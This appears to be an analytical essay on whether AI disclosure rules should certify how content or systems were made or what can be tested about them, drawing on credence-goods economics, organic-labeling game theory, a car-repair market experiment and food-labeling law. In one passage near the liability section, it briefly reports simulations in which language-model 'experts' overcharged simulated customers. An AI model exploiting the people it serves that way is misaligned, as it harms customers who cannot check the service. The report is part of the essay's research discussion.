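# Should AI disclosure rules certify how something was made or what can be checked about it?

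## Claims about how a thing was made and claims about what it does

AI disclosure rules are laws, platform policies and voluntary schemes under which sellers, publishers and developers state that artificial intelligence (AI) produced a text, image or decision, or explain how they built an AI system. The European Union, China and California have all adopted such rules since 2023, according to Lisinska and Castro's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Like other critics, Lisinska and Castro think the rules focus on the wrong thing. The critics want people to judge content and systems by what they are and do, and some want rules to certify testable properties, such as accuracy or an error rate. The dispute rests on a distinction, much older than AI, between claims about how a thing was made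 and claims about what it does.

Suppose an online shop sells two digital pictures of the same castle at the same price. The files match pixel for pixel, but only one description includes the words "made with AI". The *Creativity Standards* of Etsy, a large online marketplace for craft goods, allow sellers to offer pictures they generate with AI from original prompts, but require them to disclose the use of AI in the listing.

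The buyer has learned that one seller reports a certain history, but nothing about the picture itself, since the colours, the resolution and the castle are the same in both files. Many buyers will also conclude that a person made the other picture, although nobody has said so. That conclusion can make a big difference to what they think of the picture. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to attribute works they like to humans, whatever the real source, and cites earlier evidence that people lower their ratings when they learn, after a first look, that AI made a work.

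Hardly anyone could check how a picture was made. If faces are any guide, buyers cannot do it by eye. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that viewers could reliably tell an AI-generated face from a human-made one. A laboratory could not tell the castles apart either, because every test of identical pixels gives the same result. The evidence would have to come from outside the picture: the seller's drafts, the logs of a software account, or a signed record attached to the file. Etsy's standards allow the company to ask for extra photographs of vintage items, but their passage on AI pictures mentions only the seller's own disclosure. Sellers have little to gain from falsely writing "made with AI" but can profit from leaving it out, so unlabelled pictures most need checking.

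### The terms

A *process claim* describes how a thing was made. "Made with AI" and "trained on licensed data" are process claims. So is the claim that meat is kosher, which depends on how people slaughtered the animal and handled the meat. A *product claim* describes a property of the finished thing, such as the error rate of a translation program. The wording of a claim does not always show which kind it is. "Decaffeinated" sounds like the name of a process, but the drinker wants to know how much caffeine is in the cup, and a laboratory can measure that.

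Lawyers have argued for a century over the distinction between how a good is made and what it does. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, separates information on whether a good may harm its user from information on whether its production harmed workers, animals or the environment, and notes that facts about production need not be detectable in the good itself. In 1918 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping the products of child labour between states, partly on the ground that the goods themselves were harmless. The Court overruled that decision in 1941.

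*Certification* means that a third party states, after inspection or testing, that a claim is true. Stahl and Strausz (2017) give labelling institutions, commercial testing agencies and credit-rating agencies as examples of certifiers. A claim carries little information if anyone can make it freely, whether or not it is true. McCluskey's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods* (2000) calls an organic label that a producer issues without outside monitoring "cheap talk", and compares a label backed by credible monitoring to a guarantee. The line in the Etsy listing is a disclosure that nobody has certified.

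AI disclosure comes in two forms. *Content disclosure* is notice that someone used AI to make or alter a particular text, image, sound or video. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) gives examples from social media: "AI Info" labels on Meta's platforms, "AI-generated" on TikTok, and "Altered or synthetic content" on YouTube. *Deployment disclosure* is notice that an AI system is in use, or information about how its developer built or tested it and how well it performs. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) describes one example, a Utah law that requires state-regulated businesses to disclose when they use AI with customers. The official who runs the programme gave this reason for it: "They just want to be able to know."

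A deployment disclosure can contain process claims, about how a system was made, and product claims, about what it does. According to a summary by LawAI, a legal research institute, California's AB 2013 covers facts about training data, such as its sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or licensed material. Those are process claims. A published error rate for the same system would be a product claim.

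Economists also classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good* before purchase; McCluskey's example is parsley, which people buy as a garnish for its fresh look. Buyers can judge an *experience good*, such as tinned food, only after using it. They cannot judge a *credence good*, such as kosher food, even after use, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. These labels fit single attributes better than whole goods. In an example from the US Department of Agriculture, shoppers learn whether they like a brand of canned tuna by eating it, but eating it doesn't reveal whether the fishing boat harmed dolphins.

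Some economists use "credence good" for a different situation, in which an expert seller, such as a doctor or car mechanic, knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck et al. (2011) compare the two usages in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Most disputes over AI labels concern qualities that are hard to judge even after purchase, though a chatbot that gives medical advice also resembles the doctor's case.

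An attribute can also move from one class to another. Grolleau and Caswell (2006), in *Interaction Between Food Attributes in Markets*, point out that opaque packaging turns the colour of a food from a search attribute into an experience attribute, and that a mandatory label on genetically modified ingredients turns a credence attribute into one shoppers can look up before buying. The label does this only if it is true, so the burden of checking moves from the shopper to whoever polices the label.

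### Process or product, checkable or not

A claim about how something was made can be easier to check than a claim about the product itself, as food labeling shows. The word "organic" has served both as a product standard, such as no observed pesticides, and as a process standard for farming without synthetic chemicals. Grolleau and Caswell note that measuring the absence of residues in food may cost too much, and that inspecting how the farmer manages the land may be cheaper. Many product claims are also hard for shoppers to check themselves. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, observes that a typical consumer has no practical way to test food for its protein content or for *E. coli*.

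A claim can be about how a thing was made or about what it does. Whether the claim is *verifiable*, meaning that someone other than the seller can check it at reasonable cost, is a separate question. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of claim, and there are AI examples of each.

| | Outsiders can test it | Outsiders can barely test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Process claim** | "An AI system made this image", where the image carries a watermark | "A human being wrote this novel" |
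| **Product claim** | "This system gets 4% of the answers wrong on this fixed test" | "This system never fails catastrophically", where such failures are very rare |

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer places in AI output so that a detector can recognise it. It is a *trace*, a sign that the production process leaves in the product and that a test can find. Where the watermark survives, anyone with the right detector can confirm the claim about how the output was made. Lisinska and Castro stress the importance of having the right detector, since the tool is usually proprietary and works only for one company's watermark. Finding the pattern is good evidence that AI made the output, but failing to find it shows very little, because people can strip watermarks out or use a generator that never adds them.

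The novel is the harder case because its seller claims that something did not happen, and a writer who used no AI leaves no mark in the text to prove it. Software that guesses from style makes mistakes in both media and prose. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that text detectors wrongly flag formal academic writing, prose by non-native speakers and heavily edited text. *Dream machine* (2026) recounts that in early 2026 YouTube's systems labelled a clay animation as AI-generated, although its maker had shot it by hand, frame by frame. Signed file records cannot prove it either. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) explains that C2PA, an open technical standard for recording where a file came from, can verify which device or tool produced the file and that nobody has modified it since, but not that a human made the work without AI help.

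An error rate on a fixed test is a claim about what a system does. The questions and right answers stay the same, so anyone with access to the system can rerun the test and compare the figures. The claim covers only that test and no other use, but within that limit it is about as checkable as a claim can be.

Rare failures are also facts about what a product does, but testing often misses them. If a system fails once in a million uses, a trial of ten thousand uses will miss the fault about 99% of the time. Ordinary use doesn't always reveal faults either. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) argue in *AI as a Credence Good* that buyers of AI services can see price and speed but often cannot judge reliability even afterwards, for instance when code breaks only in unusual circumstances or a legal answer persuades a reader who is not a lawyer.

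Calling a claim "verifiable" therefore requires saying who can check it. The buyer of the castle can check its resolution, a laboratory can check the caffeine in coffee, and an independent tester can check an error rate. Some claims can be checked only by an auditor to whom the maker shows private material, such as farm records, training data licences or an author's drafts. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), on AI in scholarship, prefers evidence of this sort, such as documented workflows, to the probability score that a detector assigns to a finished text. Other claims cannot be checked by anyone, because no trace or record exists. Academic publishing often relies on claims of this kind. Editors and reviewers who took part in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described statements on AI use as resting on honour, and one remarked that "there is no proof in any sense".

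Records can change who is able to check how a thing was made. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how tamper-evident logs, digital signatures and hardware attestations lower the cost of verifying the process behind an output. A writer who kept such logs from the first draft would move the novel some way to the left in the table, but one who finished the book last year without them cannot create them now.

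### The critics' argument

The case against process labels has several authors, and they seldom lay out the whole chain. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Claims that nobody can check tend to become false, because a dishonest seller gets the same price as an honest one and has lower costs.
2. Outsiders usually cannot check how people made AI content or AI systems.
3. Buyers need to know what a thing does, and how it was made does not matter to them except as a clue to that.
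4. Testers can measure what a thing does.
5. People understand labels about results better than labels about process, and make more use of them.

Disclosure rules should certify testable properties of the finished thing, such as accuracy, error rates or whether an image misleads, instead of its origin.

Lisinska and Castro mainly address the second and third premises. They imagine readers distrusting an accurate, well-researched report because it is labeled "AI-generated", while trusting a biased article because a person wrote it and it has no label. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants all use AI, so a notice on every such product would soon mean almost nothing. *AI for Auto-Research* similarly argues that researchers should answer for the claims and citations in their papers, whichever tools they used.

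If the critics are right about unchecked claims and hidden processes, process labels deserve little trust, but product labels might be just as bad. The critics also need the premise about testing to recommend product labels instead. The premise about what buyers need is the broadest, since it would count against a process label even if a watermark or an audit made the label perfectly reliable. The premise about how people read labels is the least necessary, because a certified error rate could still guide a regulator or a hospital's purchasing department if ordinary shoppers ignored it.

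Premises 2 and 4 are also generalisations about the table. One is that most process claims about AI belong in the right-hand column, and the other is that most product claims belong in the left. The table contains a counterexample to each, so the argument depends on how many of the claims that people care about fall in each cell. "Whether an image misleads" fits awkwardly on the critics' own list, because the answer depends on the caption, the viewer and the occasion, which a laboratory cannot determine from the file.

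The critics' proposals are also milder than their argument. Lisinska and Castro oppose compulsory AI labels, but they want governments to encourage voluntary C2PA records for all digital content, and those records mostly describe how the content was made. They would also require political campaigns to disclose materially deceptive media whether or not AI was used, which is a rule about the product.

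There are, however, two arguments for certifying how a thing was made. First, some buyers value the process itself. Kysar makes this point about goods in general. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) make it about human work in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, where they expect people to pay more for human work even when a machine could supply much the same thing. Second, some outcomes are too rare to test for, so how a thing was made may be the best available evidence of how it will behave.

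## Why claims that buyers cannot check tend to become false

The critics' first premise, that claims nobody can check tend to become false, comes from economics. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly by asking what buyers can find out about a seller's claim and what they can do to the seller afterwards.

Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970, and four years later, in *Advertising as Information*, he explained why sellers are ever truthful about either. A shop that advertises a style of dress it doesn't stock draws visitors who leave without buying and trust its next advertisement less. It can still exaggerate a little, because a visitor who has already made the trip may settle for slightly less than the advertisement promised. If a brand of canned tuna tastes worse than advertised, the buyer's main recourse is not to buy it again.

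The threat of losing repeat customers keeps sellers honest about some claims but not others. Nelson thought a seller who depends on repeat customers will tell the truth if a false belief would bring him no extra first-time sales, or if he can make the claim true at no extra cost. "A remedy for upset stomachs" is credible because a firm that attracts customers with stomach trouble may as well sell them a stomach remedy. "Most soothing" is worthless because the maker of the least soothing remedy would print it too.

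Sellers have a reason to falsely label a book "written entirely by a human", because some readers will buy it if they believe the claim, and writing a book costs far more than generating one. They have little reason to falsely label a book "made with AI", because that label wins few extra customers. Claims that buyers cannot check therefore tend to become false only when they are worth faking.

### What buyers need and what they got

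Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to Nelson's scheme, with repairs as the typical case. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the argument that competing firms tend to prescribe repairs that would solve the problem but are not necessary, because customers lack the skill to judge what the car needs and one firm can diagnose and fix the fault more cheaply than two. In their own model, two workshops charge the same hourly price and customers can pay for a second opinion. Every equilibrium of that model involves fraud, and the amount depends on how long each workshop's queue is.

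There is evidence that sellers' claims tend to become false when buyers cannot check them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. McCluskey mentions an investigation in which staff at Sears Automotive Centers recommended unnecessary repairs in 90% of test cases.

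Economists trace both senses of "credence good" to Darby and Karni. In the other sense, which covers organic food and dolphin-safe tuna, the buyer knows what she wants but never learns whether she got it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out that customers of experts often face both problems at once.

Process labels, like the labels on tuna, make claims that buyers cannot check. Sheldon objects, with some justification, that research on food labels has looked almost only at whether buyers got what they wanted. Buyers may also rely on someone else's word that an attribute matters, and a firm that sells food without genetically modified ingredients both persuades them that they need it and supplies it. A company selling "AI-free" certificates would have the same two roles.

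### McCluskey's game

McCluskey models organic labeling as a game between a producer and a buyer. The producer claims to be organic, then chooses between organic farming, which costs *b* per period, and conventional farming, which costs less, *e*. The price *a* is the same either way, because a lower price would reveal the cheating. Patience is measured by *δ*, the value today of one unit of money due next period, so an income of *x* every period forever is worth *x*/(1 − *δ*) today.

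Suppose that buyers find out after eating the food whether it was organic. In a single sale the producer cheats, because cheating is cheaper and he will never see the buyer again. Repeated sales can keep him honest if buyers return until he deceives them and then never return. Honesty earns him *a* − *b* in every period, while deception earns *a* − *e* once. He stays honest if

(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *δ*) > *a* − *e*.

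McCluskey gives no figures. In an invented example with a price of 10, an honest cost of 6, a cheating cost of 4 and a *δ* of 0.9, honesty is worth 4/0.1 = 40 to the producer and one detected deception is worth 6. With this price and these costs, the producer stays honest unless *δ* falls below about a third.

The result depends on the relationship having no known end. If both sides know which sale will be the last, the producer will cheat on it, so he has no reason to protect his reputation in the sale before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, so he cheats from the start. McCluskey uses a solution from earlier work on reputation. If a few producers would farm organically whatever the profit, buyers cannot be sure whether a producer is one of them, and a selfish producer gains by behaving honestly for a while.

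Now suppose the buyer never finds out. The food satisfies her equally either way, so she has no reason to punish the producer, however often she returns. With the invented figures, the producer can cheat forever and make 6/0.1 = 60, compared with 40 for honesty.

A buyer who trusts the label pays the organic price for conventional food. If she realizes that the producer has an incentive to cheat, she won't pay extra for the label, and a producer with organic costs cannot survive on the conventional price. McCluskey infers that somebody must be monitoring organic food because people pay premiums for it, but trusting buyers would pay those premiums even without monitoring. She also notes that some people buy dolphin-safe tuna without believing the label, to avoid offending a friend.

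Monitoring by a third party changes the result. In McCluskey's version, scientists working for the government or an environmental group check some of the products, and a cheating producer faces a probability *p* of exposure in each period. Buyers cannot judge the food, but they can read the news, and they stop buying from anyone whom the monitors expose. The producer stays honest if

*p* · [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] · (*a* − *b*) ≥ *b* − *e*.

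The right-hand side is the cost he saves by cheating once, 2 in the example. The left-hand side is the chance of losing his honest profit from the next period onwards times the size of that profit, which is 9 × 4 = 36. So *p* must be at least 2/36, or about 5.6%. The same threshold applies to a producer who plans to cheat until he is caught, because at 5.6% his expected profit is 40, the same as if he stayed honest.

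Even constant inspection can fall short of a detection rate of one in eighteen. McCluskey notes in a footnote that *p* can combine how often a monitor visits a producer with how often the producer tricks him. If an inspector visits in every period but spots cheating only one time in twenty, *p* is 5%, and cheating until caught is worth about 41, slightly more than honesty. A laboratory test that never errs, applied to one batch in ten, gives a *p* of 10%, which is comfortably enough to deter cheating. The weakness of inspections matters in practice, since the Missouri farmer Randy Constant held an organic certificate during the years in which he sold ordinary grain as organic.

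The threshold is also sensitive to the other figures. The table changes one at a time, always with invented numbers.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| None (price 10, honest cost 6, cheating cost 4, *δ* = 0.9) | 5.6% |
| Cheating cost falls from 4 to 1 | 14% |
| Price falls from 10 to 7 | 22% |
| *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 50% |
| *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | No rate is high enough |

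Generative AI has made it easier to pass off a book as "human-made", since a novel that takes an honest writer a year or more may take a dishonest one an afternoon. Price premiums help to keep sellers honest because they give sellers something to lose. Darby (1975), in *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition*, describes a good reputation as an investment. A new producer of high-quality goods has to sell at the low-quality price until customers learn to trust the brand, and recovers the loss through higher prices later. If competition removes the higher prices, the producer has little to lose by cheating. A low *δ* fits sellers who expect to be gone soon, such as an online shop that can close and reopen under another name.

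This model applies to performance claims as well as process claims, so critics can use it against process labels only to the extent that inspectors catch false claims about origin less often than false claims about performance.

Sellers can sometimes prove their honesty without an inspector. McCluskey suggests that an organic grower could invite customers to visit the farm, or could point to the spots on his fruit if spotted fruit costs him less to produce than it costs a conventional grower. A novelist's drafts would work the same way as long as they remain tedious to fake, but a language model can now write drafts too.

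### What labels cost and who pays for them

Even an honest label has costs, and economists disagree about who gains from it. Sheldon reviews a model he built with Brian Roe, in which each firm must spend money it cannot recover to enter the market. Without credible labels, a single firm survives and sells a low-quality good at a monopoly price. A certified label lets a second firm enter with a better good, which gives buyers more choice, and competition between the two firms lowers prices.

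Bonroy and Constantatos showed that this good result depends on the entry cost. Without that cost, two firms selling indistinguishable goods push the price as low as it can go. A label then lets them separate into a better and a worse brand, so both can charge more. Poorer buyers pay more for the worse brand and lose their even chance of getting the better one cheaply. An "AI-free" seal could likewise raise prices for readers who don't care how a book was written, if it splits one market into two.

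The firms that write a private standard may also set it too high or too low. According to Sheldon's review, a monopolist may prefer a laxer standard than would be best for society, while the higher-quality of two rival firms has a reason to want a stricter one, because a wide quality gap between their goods reduces price competition. Governments can also choose the wrong level. If only the state may certify, and its standard is unprofitable for the higher-quality firm, the higher-quality good disappears. Sheldon and Roe found that allowing private certificates alongside the official one makes this less likely. McCluskey adds that a single national standard makes labels easier to understand and cheaper to enforce, but gives producers no reason to exceed it and can become outdated as tastes and technology change.

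Someone also has to pay for inspections. McCluskey describes the results of monitoring as a public good. Every buyer would like others to bear the cost, so the government may have to tax the buyers or producers who benefit. Producers can instead pay for the inspections themselves, but an inspector who depends on a farmer's fee has less reason to look hard, and in the model a less careful inspector lowers *p* even if he visits just as often. Sheldon raises a related worry about public regulators, whose advisers may have financial ties to the firms they judge or may hope to work for them later.

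Retailers could do the checking, since they buy in bulk and have reputations to protect. *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains* (Zambujal-Oliveira, Silva and Vasconcelos, 2025) retells a case that shows why they may check only some of the time. Checking is expensive, and if a supermarket always checked, its supplier would be honest and the supermarket would have no reason to check. In the equilibrium, the supermarket checks less than 40% of the time, and the supplier farms organically less than 40% of the time.

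### Liability instead of labels

A legislator who doubts all these labels could drop them and make sellers liable for bad results, whatever process they used. Dulleck et al. tested liability in a laboratory market modelled on car repair.

The 936 participants, all students, played 16 rounds as buyers or sellers. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to need a minor or a major service and did not know which. The seller posted a price for each. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the buyer needed, then chose which service to perform and which price to charge. The minor service cost the seller 2 units and the major one 6. A service that solved the problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Anyone who did not trade got 1.6.

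The experimenters switched four conditions on and off independently, which gave sixteen versions of the experiment. Under liability, a seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, a seller had to charge for the service he performed. "Verifiable" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since the buyer can check what she received but not whether she needed it. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and with competition they could choose among four sellers.

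In theory, a market with neither liability nor verifiability should collapse when sellers have no competitors, and either rule alone should be enough for full and efficient trade. The results below are for the versions without reputation or competition.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
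| Buyers who needed the major service but got the minor one | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Buyers who needed and got the minor service but paid for the major one | 88% | ruled out | 75% | ruled out |
| Average profit of a buyer | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability mattered a great deal, while verifiability had almost no effect. Without liability, the average buyer would have earned more by not trading and collecting 1.6. Verifiability was supposed to lead sellers to post prices with an equal profit margin on both services, which would have removed the reason to perform the wrong one. Sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time, and usually chose prices that made the minor service more profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer opened their 2006 survey with the familiar advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part, but Dulleck et al. later cited that advice as an example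 of a remedy that does not work.

Reputation and competition did not replace liability either. When neither rule applied, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63%, but sellers still gave an insufficient service in 56% of cases where the buyer needed the major one. Letting buyers choose among sellers lowered prices and raised trade to 73%, but sellers then gave an insufficient service in 73% of such cases. Buyers did punish the cheating they could see. In the versions without liability, they traded in the next round 57% of the time after a service that worked and 32% after one that did not.

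The results also count against the strongest form of the premise, that sellers always cheat when buyers cannot check their claims. Even with no rules and no reputations at stake, sellers gave the right service about half the time, apparently because some cared about fairness or the buyer's welfare. The sellers were students, however, and sellers in real markets may be less honest. Chiu and Karni cite a later experiment in which car mechanics were much more likely than students to provide unnecessary services.

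The experiment's evidence about liability is limited for two reasons. First, the software prevented liable sellers from doing a bad job, so part of the effect came from the design. Real sellers often get away with bad work. Second, some bad results are hard to prove. Dulleck et al. ask how a court could establish that a patient is still in pain, and note that the result can depend on the customer's behaviour as well as the seller's. Similarly, Darby argued in 1975 that a court can enforce only what one side can show to an outsider, and that an unlimited car warranty encourages owners to drive carelessly.

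AI services that give advice or write code resemble the garage. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty (2025)* reports simulations with language models as both customers and experts. Under liability, every simulated customer chose to consult an expert, which did not happen under the other rules. Liability required the experts to solve the problems, but they always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a dislike of unequal outcomes, and most set the high price close to the monopoly level. Customers still did better than they would have by staying away. Liability had also guaranteed a working service in the students' market but done little to prevent overcharging, which occurred in 75% of cases.

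The garage example is a poor guide to process labels, though. Verifiability failed there because buyers could check what they had received but still didn't know what they needed. A reader who wants a human-written novel already knows what she wants, so a reliable check on what she received would solve her whole problem. The weak result for verifiability is no evidence that checkable process labels would be useless. Liability is also much less effective for process labels. It worked in the laboratory because a bad service left the buyer's problem unsolved, but a machine-written novel sold as human work may still please the reader, leaving no bad result for which to hold the seller liable, even though the label is false. The experiment doesn't support the critics' own remedy either, since its sellers had no certified labels.

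The law can penalise the false statement itself. *This Milk Doesn't Taste Hormone-free* (2010), a review in the online law journal Jotwell, discusses Shahar Dillbary's proposal to hold firms liable under trademark law when they quietly change a quality that customers cannot detect. Its hypothetical examples are a ranch whose expensive steaks are no longer pasture-raised and a tyre maker whose tyres are no longer union-made. Customers would hardly ever notice such changes by using the product, so a lawsuit would usually need a leak or an investigation.

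The fine needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of detection. Zambujal-Oliveira and colleagues calculate that a fine only has to exceed the cost a seller saves by cheating, but that holds when an inspection is certain to expose him. In the invented example, cheating saves 2. If a seller faces a 5% chance of exposure and cares about later sales as McCluskey's producer does, an additional fine of 4 is enough to deter him. If he plans to vanish after one sale, the fine has to be 40, which is ten times his honest profit on the sale. If his chance of exposure is one in a thousand, it has to be 2,000, which a small seller may be unable to pay.

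## Whether buyers have good reason to care how a thing was made

Inspections and fines are worth their cost only if somebody cares about the truth of how a thing was made. The critics' third premise is that how a thing was made doesn't matter, except as a clue to what the thing does. Trade bodies and regulators took a similar view of fish and maize long before anyone proposed AI labels, and Kysar wrote his 2004 article to dispute that view.

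### Tuna, maize and mountain cattle

In 1991 a dispute panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, ruled on a US ban on yellowfin tuna from Mexico. The United States had not certified that Mexico's fleet killed dolphins at a rate comparable to its own. The panel found that fishing methods "could not possibly affect tuna as a product" and so treated the ban as a plain refusal of Mexican tuna. Member countries never adopted the ruling, but trade specialists widely took it to mean that a country may not turn goods away because of how foreigners produce them.

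American regulators applied the same reasoning to crops. In 1986 a working group under President Reagan decided that genetic engineering, as a method, needed no more regulation than older ways of altering plants. Regulators compare the finished crop with its conventional counterpart and treat the two alike if they are "substantially equivalent". In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that sellers need not mention genetic modification unless the food itself differed in some important way. Kysar points out the oddity that a crop can be novel enough to earn its developer a patent and still count as equivalent to the old one.

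People who defend the distinction worry that shoppers misunderstand production methods. In one survey, only 44% of Americans rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified tomatoes do. They also worry that industries exploit concerns about production to keep out competitors. Germany once offered a lower tariff on cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that grazed for a month each year above 800 metres, which in practice favoured Switzerland.

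Kysar accepts that both things happen, but he objects that a rule against process information disregards well-founded preferences along with mistaken ones. He gives three accounts of the well-founded ones.

Some buyers want to change how firms produce things. From 1898 to 1918 the National Consumers' League, an American campaign group, certified garments made without child labour or overtime. At its peak the label covered sixty producers. It would be hard to call those shoppers confused. Many objections to genetically modified crops are similar, since they concern insects, organic farms and rural life more than the shopper's own health.

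Other buyers want to take a stand, whether or not it changes anything. This would explain why people pay extra even though one purchase has almost no effect on an industry. When FDA researchers told focus groups how common genetically modified ingredients already were, participants were more outraged that nobody had told them than worried about their health. They wanted labels so they could "send a message" to biotechnology companies.

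On the third account, buying is a moral act that matters to the buyer regardless of its consequences. For example, someone may refuse to wear fur even if she knows that refusing saves no animals.

Kysar concedes that experts are often right where the public is wrong, and that shopping is a poor substitute for regulation. He leaves open whether false process claims would destroy buyers' trust, and he thinks governments should police such claims much as they police trademarks. He is therefore arguing about whether process information is worth having, and he assumes that somebody can check it.

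The economist Amartya Sen makes a more general argument that how a thing came about can matter. He distinguished a *culmination outcome*, which is the final result alone, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes how the result came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it herself, even though she would end up in the same chair either way. Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) builds on this distinction and argues that people can value a process as well as its result.

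So a buyer who prefers one of two identical pictures need not be irrational. But Sen's contrast does not show that her reason is a good one, because a buyer who refuses pictures by painters of a certain religion also cares about the comprehensive outcome.

### The harm that a true label can do

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued against compulsory labels on genetically modified food. The economist Jayson Lusk quotes his warning that they "may well mislead and alarm consumers". Even accurate labels can do this, because shoppers assume the government would not require a notice without cause and infer that officials think the food may be dangerous. Lusk and Anne Rozan argued in 2008 that consumers take a labelling policy as a signal about safety in this way.

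False beliefs of this sort can be useful to campaigners. The Cato Institute argues that some groups sought labels on genetically modified food because they opposed the food and wanted to stigmatise it. Labels on AI content also risk stigmatising it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as made by AI.

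A compulsory label also imposes one group's concern on everyone. All sellers must keep records and separate their supplies, and shoppers who don't care about the matter pay part of the cost. In *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods* (2017), Sunstein asks whether the benefits justify the costs. Acting on concerns about how goods are made can also harm the workers who make them. Kysar reports the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's claim that the threat of a ban on goods made with child labour led textile employers to dismiss girls, and that poverty then forced many of them into prostitution.

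These objections are serious, but they do not show that process information is useless. *Labeling GM Foods* (2016), an essay in a Harvard law journal, reduces the popular argument against labels to two premises, that genetically modified food is generally safe and that labels would make people think otherwise. These premises rule out labels only if safety is the only good reason for them, and the essay responds by appealing to democracy and personal autonomy. It is also hard to weigh the benefits of labels against their costs, because economists usually infer what people value from what they buy, and shoppers cannot reveal a preference about production if nobody tells them how the goods were produced.

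The objections are much weaker against voluntary labels. A bookseller who labels human-written novels isn't issuing an official warning about the others, and readers who don't care can ignore the label. Labeling can still raise prices for those readers, but the people who want the information pay more of the cost than they would under a mandatory rule.

### Two identical pictures

Readers who say they value human work give several reasons. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the opening of a short story and asked whether they would have paid a different amount to finish it if it had been written by AI instead of a human, or the reverse. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81% said human writing was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods, and 33% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI.

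A buyer can test such reasons on the two castle pictures in the online shop. Because the files are identical, no reason that depends on how the castle looks can favour one over the other. For each remaining reason, she can ask whether it favours one file and whether "made with AI" is the fact she needs to know.

A buyer who wants a picture of a castle for a leaflet cover has no reason to care who made it or how much effort it took. Those facts matter when the thing is a message from someone. Suppose a widow receives two identically worded letters of condolence. One friend spent an evening writing hers, and the other asked a chatbot and signed the result. Only the first letter is evidence that somebody sat and thought about her husband. That is what the widow wanted, and she can't tell the letters apart by reading them more closely. Some novels and poems are like the letter in this respect,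 and others are like the leaflet. "Made with AI" is roughly the right fact to disclose here, although it also covers a writer who spent months revising and used AI only to check the spelling.

Many artists object that AI companies trained models on their work without consent. Kysar, borrowing from two philosophers of economics, notes that a delicious apple pie you know was stolen is not the same to you as an identical pie you were given. Buyers have good reason to care about consent, but a "Made with AI" label doesn't show whether artists gave it. The label covers models trained on licensed pictures as well as those trained on pictures taken without permission, and a human illustrator can copy a stranger's composition too. A buyer who cares about consent needs the claim "trained on licensed data". A law giving artists a right to payment would protect them better, because it would not depend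 on buyers reading labels.

The buyer may also care about jobs and want her money to reach a person who makes pictures for a living. That reason holds up too, but both sellers in the shop may be people. The one who used AI may be a trained illustrator trying to keep up with cheaper rivals, and the other may run a company that pays its staff badly. Knowing who receives the money would help the buyer. She could also buy the cheaper file and give the difference to a fund for artists, unless she wants the craft itself to continue, which a donation may not achieve.

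If generating one picture with AI used more electricity than drawing another, a buyer who worries about the climate has a reason to prefer the drawing. But an illustrator who works at a computer for three days also uses electricity, so the buyer cannot tell from the word "AI" which picture used more. She needs an energy figure for each. A tax on emissions would also influence buyers who never check those figures.

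One reason buyers may care how a thing was made is that they want to deal with a person. Suppose a lonely man calls a helpline, where a volunteer and a machine would say the same sentences in the same voice. Either would serve him equally well if he wanted a clinic's opening hours, but only the volunteer would do if he wanted somebody to know how he was. A critic might answer that "a conversation with a human being" describes the service, so the claim is really a product claim. But no recording of the call could settle whether the claim was true, so the testing that critics recommend would not help him.

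A notice of AI origin gives buyers the information they need if they care about authorship or companionship. Buyers who care about consent, jobs or energy have equally genuine reasons, but the notice is only a rough proxy for those concerns, and direct regulation would often do more to address them.

### When the process is the evidence

A news photograph of a bridge lying in a river is a reason to believe that the bridge fell, because if the bridge had been standing, the camera would have recorded it standing. An AI system could produce an identical file whether or not the bridge had fallen.

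Critics concede that process can be a clue, but this usually does little to weaken their case, because a tester can measure the thing directly. Nobody can do that with the picture of the bridge, because its value as evidence lies in the connection between the scene and the file. Certifying whether the image misleads doesn't help either. A certifier would first have to find out whether the bridge fell, and a viewer who already knew that would have little need for the picture.

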